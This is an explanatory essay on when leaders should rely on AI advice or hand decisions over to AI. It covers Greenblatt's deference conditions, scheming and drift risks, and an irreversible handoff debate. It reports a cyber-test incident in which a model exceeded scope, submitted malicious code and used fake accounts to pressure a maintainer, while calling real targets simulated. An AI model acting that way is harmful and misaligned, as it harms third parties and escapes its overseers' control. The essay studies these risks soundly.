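Earlier research that Shaw and Nave cite found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. But events that a good forecaster gives an 80% chance should fail to happen one time in five, so a leader who drops a forecaster after its first miss may be dropping an excellent one.

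Leaders can also distrust AI advice only when it is inconvenient. A chief executive who doesn't want to pause training can reject an AI's advice to do so on the grounds that AI makes mistakes, then accept the same system's advice on a product launch. Davidson's proposed rules for advisors would let the AI point out this bias, but the executive could dismiss that as well.

Teaching leaders to be more suspicious of AI in general could therefore make them follow less wrong advice but reject more correct advice. Payment and feedback worked better in the puzzle experiment, making participants more likely to reject wrong advice and slightly more likely to follow correct advice (from 88% to 92%).

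### What Forethought proposes

*AI for AI for Epistemics* proposes different remedies for different kinds of tools. Forecasting is the easiest case, since forecasts can be checked against events and a public track record helps good tools win users. Forethought mainly wants better data for testing forecasting methods on past events, along with models trained only on older text. This does not solve the problem of forecasts about the distant future. A forecaster that everyone trusts could also change the outcome it predicts, for example by forecasting a bank run, though Forethought thinks this will not be a serious problem for a long time.

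Trust lock-in is the main danger for tools that track misinformation. Responsible organisations tend to have more of the editorial judgement and expertise currently needed to build a good one. Once AI can do that work, building one will mainly require computing power, which propagandists can buy too. Forethought therefore wants responsible developers to start early and to make their tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust.

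Starting early could itself cause lock-in if the first tool is mediocre. Forethought answers that some tool will be first anyway, and that it would be bad if only people who don't worry about lock-in competed to build it. This is a good reason for careful developers to take part, but it doesn't ensure that users will switch when something better appears. Inspecting a tool could reveal that it hides evidence against its owner, but not whether its judgement on a disputed moral question is correct.

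Forethought worries most about epistemic misalignment in conceptual research. It suggests studying how current tools fail and collecting examples of wise human decisions now, because gathering them takes human time. It also hopes an AI could improve by playing against itself, as AlphaGo did. But while the rules of Go determine who has won, the winner of a philosophical debate may just be the more persuasive side, so developers would need some other reason to think the process leads to truth. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of the solution.

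It also argues that organisations that serve the public good should ideally build these tools, but few can afford the computing power. As a compromise, smaller independent groups could test the tools that large companies build and publish the results. They could do some of this testing cheaply, even without knowing the right answers. For example, an evaluator could give an AI advisor the same decision twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. If the advisor changes its recommendation, leaders have a good reason not to rely on it, though a consistent answer may still be wrong.

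## When should leaders rely on AI advice, and when should they hand over the decision?

A president who reads an AI's brief on a treaty, questions the negotiators and then decides is taking advice. Signing because the AI recommends it, when nobody on the staff can check its reasoning, is deference. Handoff goes further, with AIs rather than humans making most research and strategic decisions, including which treaties to seek.

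Leaders can defer to AI on some tasks and not on others. For example, a good track record might justify deferring on forecasts but not on national strategy.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, sets out what would have to be true before people move from taking AI advice to handing over decisions. Greenblatt expects competition to push developers toward handing over decisions, because those who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind. He also expects that sufficiently capable AIs will be impossible to control if they are misaligned. Under what he calls full deference, AIs would do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, handle outside dangers such as rival AI projects, and set the strategy.

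Greenblatt thinks deferring to AI is probably the best option if there is very little time and no way to get more. He also says that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying time for safety work would be much better.

### Greenblatt's conditions

Deferring to AIs requires that they not be scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims while appearing to cooperate. Greenblatt considers this a large part of the difficulty, but mostly sets it aside as a separate problem and asks what else deference would require.

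The AIs must also work faithfully on tasks whose results nobody can check. A model can write reliable code and still do careless or slanted work on questions like how much effort to divert from safety research to staying ahead of a rival. Greenblatt expects companies to fix failures that show up quickly in ordinary use, because those make their products less useful. They have less reason to fix failures that customers never notice.

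Finally, the AIs need good strategic judgment where feedback is poor or absent. They would have to foresee safety problems and decide when it is safe to build more capable AIs. They would also have to maintain that judgment through an enormous amount of work. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of copies, each running at perhaps 50 times human speed for months. Over that time they could drift from their original aims or talk each other into false beliefs.

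Greenblatt's target is AI judgment about as good as that of the top human experts in AI safety. Those experts disagree strongly with each other, which suggests that good judgment is hard to achieve. He replies that the judgment of any of several well-known researchers would probably be good enough, and that mistakes might make the work perhaps five times slower without ruining it. Human researchers doing the same work would also have the same disagreements.

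That last reply shows only that AIs might do no worse than people, and both could fail. The slowdown also matters more than Greenblatt allows. If a job has to be finished in three months and AIs need fifteen, handing it to them won't meet the deadline.

Developers would struggle to test for these qualities. They need to know how the AIs behave on work that nobody can check, at a scale too expensive to try even once. Some of the work, such as building smarter AIs, is also too dangerous for a trial run. But unlike people who assess human experts, developers could give models different habits of reasoning and compare the results on past events. Greenblatt expects tests to help developers improve their models but not to provide much assurance, and thinks the testing would probably be "a huge mess" if developers had only a few months.

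### Good advice, bad conduct

An AI can also give sound advice and then act against it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on and turned off the model's usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

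*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation to find out why this happened. The model frequently attacked even when, asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. It also often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

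A minister could therefore ask an AI whether it would be wrong to deceive a foreign government, get an excellent answer, and learn little about what the same AI would do if told to secure a deal with that government. The answer may still be useful, since the minister can act on it. A good record as an advisor is a reason to ask the AI for more advice, but it is only weak evidence that the AI would behave well if given the power to act.

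An AI that can wrongly persuade itself that real people are simulated could also do so after a handoff. That should concern anyone planning one, even though a hacking test is very different from statecraft and a model that sincerely believed its targets were simulated was not trying to hurt anyone. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning shows that it thinks it is in a simulation.

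### Could good AIs improve their successors?

Greenblatt doesn't think the first AIs to take over decisions would have to be perfect. He hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which the AIs start out good enough to make each new generation better aligned and wiser than the last. For example, an AI that wants to be correctable would help its developers find and fix the ways it isn't. If the first AIs fall short of that starting point, their errors could grow instead.

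Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how hard it is to reach. Keeping each generation safe would also take extra work, which could be anywhere from negligible to ten times the work of making the AIs more capable. Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, and with a lead of perhaps a month over outside dangers, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. This guess leaves out the chance of a bad start, where most of the difficulty seems to lie.

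Cotton-Barratt raised a similar worry in the Forethought article on automating conceptual research. An AI that sincerely wanted to be better aligned could apply its full intelligence to the task, but it would be hard to know whether it had started in the right place. Developers might also succeed in aligning one generation of AI and find that their methods fail on the next. Cotton-Barratt therefore wants AI to get much better at conceptual research on alignment, so that people have grounds for confidence rather than relying on luck.

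### Why Greenblatt prefers weaker AIs

Greenblatt would hand over safety research and strategy as soon as AIs are slightly above the minimum ability needed to take over that work, rather than wait for the wisest possible AI. He expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme and harder to oversee during training.

Waiting for a smarter AI would also save little time. If people need several months to prepare a safe handoff, that preparation would be the main delay whether they hand over to an AI that works 20 times as fast as humans or to a smarter one that works 500 times as fast. The first AI could also do the equivalent of years of human thinking about whether to hand over to the smarter one.

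Greenblatt worries that companies may keep delaying handoff while they build ever more powerful AI, because handoff sounds more frightening than training another model.

Greenblatt acknowledges a weakness in his plan. Strategic decisions offer little data to learn from, so an AI may need to learn as efficiently as a top human expert before anyone can defer to it. But an AI that learned that efficiently, and from far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, might soon become vastly superhuman, leaving no moderately capable AI to hand over to. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident.

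### Decades of thinking in three months

Rough arithmetic shows why an early handoff can look attractive. In a hypothetical case, a responsible AI company has a reckless rival that is three months from setting off an intelligence explosion. To deal with this safely, the company needs advances in machine learning, philosophy and strategy that would normally take people 25 to 125 years. To finish in three months, the work has to go 100 to 500 times as fast as usual.

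AIs working without human checks might manage that. Suppose 100,000 AIs replace 1,000 human researchers, and each thinks 50 times as fast as a person and gets three times as much done by working around the clock. The larger workforce might multiply output by only ten to twenty, because the AIs would get in each other's way. Together, these factors give a 1,500- to 3,000-fold speed-up, which leaves a wide margin.

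If people have to understand and check everything, the speed-up might be only tenfold, because following new conceptual work is about as hard as doing it. Three months would then produce two and a half years' worth of progress. The company would need two and a half years to finish even the 25-year version of the job, and twelve and a half years for the longer one.

All of these figures are guesses. The estimated speed-up for unchecked work is probably too high, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow the machine learning research. The calculation also assumes that the AIs reason about concepts as well as good human researchers. If they are noticeably worse, using more of them may not help, because conceptual work is hard to split into pieces that weaker reasoners can handle.

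The three-month deadline matters most. If an agreement with the rival extended it to two and a half years, the company could do the 25-year job with human checks and would not need a handoff. Even without an agreement, the rival might run into trouble or a government might step in. A company that hands control to scheming AIs after one month loses those chances, so a mistaken handoff does more harm the earlier it happens.

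The argument also relies on the company being responsible. Many companies would race. A chief executive or government planning to seize power would welcome AIs that no one else was checking, and might be able to remove any safeguards in their way. Larger models may also be less likely to scheme, for instance because they can learn from fewer and better training examples. If so, there would be less reason to hand over to a weak one. But the risk of theft favours handing over early, because a rival that stole a weaker model would gain less from it.

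The same reasoning supports teaching AI to do conceptual research sooner, as Cotton-Barratt wants, since a company could then hand over to a smaller and probably safer model. This only helps if the company chooses the smaller model. If it keeps training until a fixed date, or never hands over, the extra skill could mainly make its AIs more dangerous.

### Could advisors talk leaders out of it?

Advice might also remove the deadline. Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that good advisors would warn against an uncontrolled intelligence explosion if it were dangerous, and that people could then coordinate to prevent it. For this to work, people have to trust the advisors, and the advisors have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find out what is true. Different AIs and their users also need enough common ground to trust each other's reasoning.

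Goldhaber describes two ways AI advisors could help. In one, everyone has an honest advisor, and most people learn that they stand to lose from the intelligence explosion. Because they know everyone else is getting similarly good advice, they realise they are in a large majority, and public pressure stops the race. In the other, advisors help governments understand each other's position. This matters because states may be tempted to sabotage rival AI projects before anyone gains a decisive advantage, and a government that misreads its rival could start a conflict by mistake.

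How much this would help depends on what the governments want. If each would stop provided the other did too, the obstacle is fear of being the only one to stop, and trusted advice could remove that fear. If each would rather race ahead while the other stops, an honest advisor might tell both to race, and they would then need inspections and penalties as well as advice. Goldhaber expects the advisors to suggest hardware and institutions for verifying an agreement, but someone would still have to build them in time.

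Goldhaber also gives reasons to doubt the whole idea. AI companies have a strong incentive to make their models play down catastrophic risks. Advisors might give each user convincing support for what that user already believes, and wise AI may take longer to build than AI that is merely smarter. Goldhaber opposes designing advisors to argue for a pause, because people who oppose a pause would then have no reason to trust them.

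Goldhaber's plan requires much less of AI than Greenblatt's. The advisors would not have to be superhuman or run anything, and people could still overrule them if they were wrong. It makes sense to try this plan first. However, it needs many governments and companies to listen to the advice, while a single company could carry out a handoff alone.

### Which decisions should stay with humans?

Even after full deference to AIs, Greenblatt would leave humans in charge of long-run questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth and what to do with the resources of space. The AIs would accept correction and shutdown through an official process. They would gather influence and resources only in order to hand them back to people.

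In practice, some questions about values would come up much sooner. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that lobbies a government to reduce the risk of takeover. The AI would have to decide how much persuasion is acceptable, and whether the answer changes if a rival AI is using superhuman persuasion on the same officials.

Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar at Forethought who writes the blog *Bentham's Bulldog*, would hand over much more. On Forethought's podcast with Fin Moorhouse, Adelstein argued that giving AI the high-stakes decisions is the most likely route to a great future. Adelstein thinks that permanently fixing today's human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, and that drifting without a direction would be barely better. The alternative Adelstein proposes is to build AIs that people trust to do moral philosophy. Adelstein leans towards telling them to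 do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want after reflection, but expects both instructions to lead to the same outcome.

The two also discussed whether a handoff should be reversible. If people can take back control, they can correct the AI's ethical mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. An irreversible handoff would protect good decisions from human weakness, but people would first need to be nearly certain of the AI's values.

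That certainty is hard to get, because people may be unable to recognise philosophy that is better than their own. AIs could design tests for other AIs, or developers could train several AIs to reason in different ways and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Moorhouse doubts that using AIs to evaluate other AIs would work well enough.

Stefan Torges challenges the idea on different grounds in *How long is the long reflection?* (Forethought, November 2026). The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would work out what it values. In 2018, MacAskill suggested that it might involve ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. Torges has the impression that thinkers in the field now take seriously the possibility that AI could shorten it to weeks or months.

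Torges separates learning facts from "becoming", which means changing what one values. AI can greatly speed up learning, and once it has proved reliable, people have good reason to defer to it on facts. But according to Torges, people's values change through experience and practice, which take human time. Suppose an AI simulates someone's future and reports that, after enough reflection, this person would give up a desire for revenge. The person would still want revenge after hearing this. If people handed choices about values to AI, they would live in a world shaped by values they do not hold and may find alien.

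Adelstein could answer that what matters is that the future is good, even if people today wouldn't like it. This answer depends on objective moral truths existing and on an AI being able to find them. Torges accepts that AI could help people discover such truths if they exist, but points out that people would still have to want to act on them. Since philosophers have not settled whether moral truths exist, the case for handing over factual questions is much stronger than the case for handing over questions of value.

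### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of AI companies publicly discussed the question in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026, Axios) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026, Newsweek) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

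Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Axios stood by its report. Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society, which he opposes, and letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that he also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

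People can support human control in principle and still expect to lose it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. As The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball says people hold this view because they think the change is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

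Amodei's distinction is clear for cars and cancer drugs, but less clear for research that builds the next generation of AI. This research is a task, but whoever does it shapes the systems leaders will later rely on. Amodei wants humans to supervise it meaningfully and says companies may need to slow or stop it if it lacks that supervision. Under Greenblatt's full deference, AIs would do almost all of this research.
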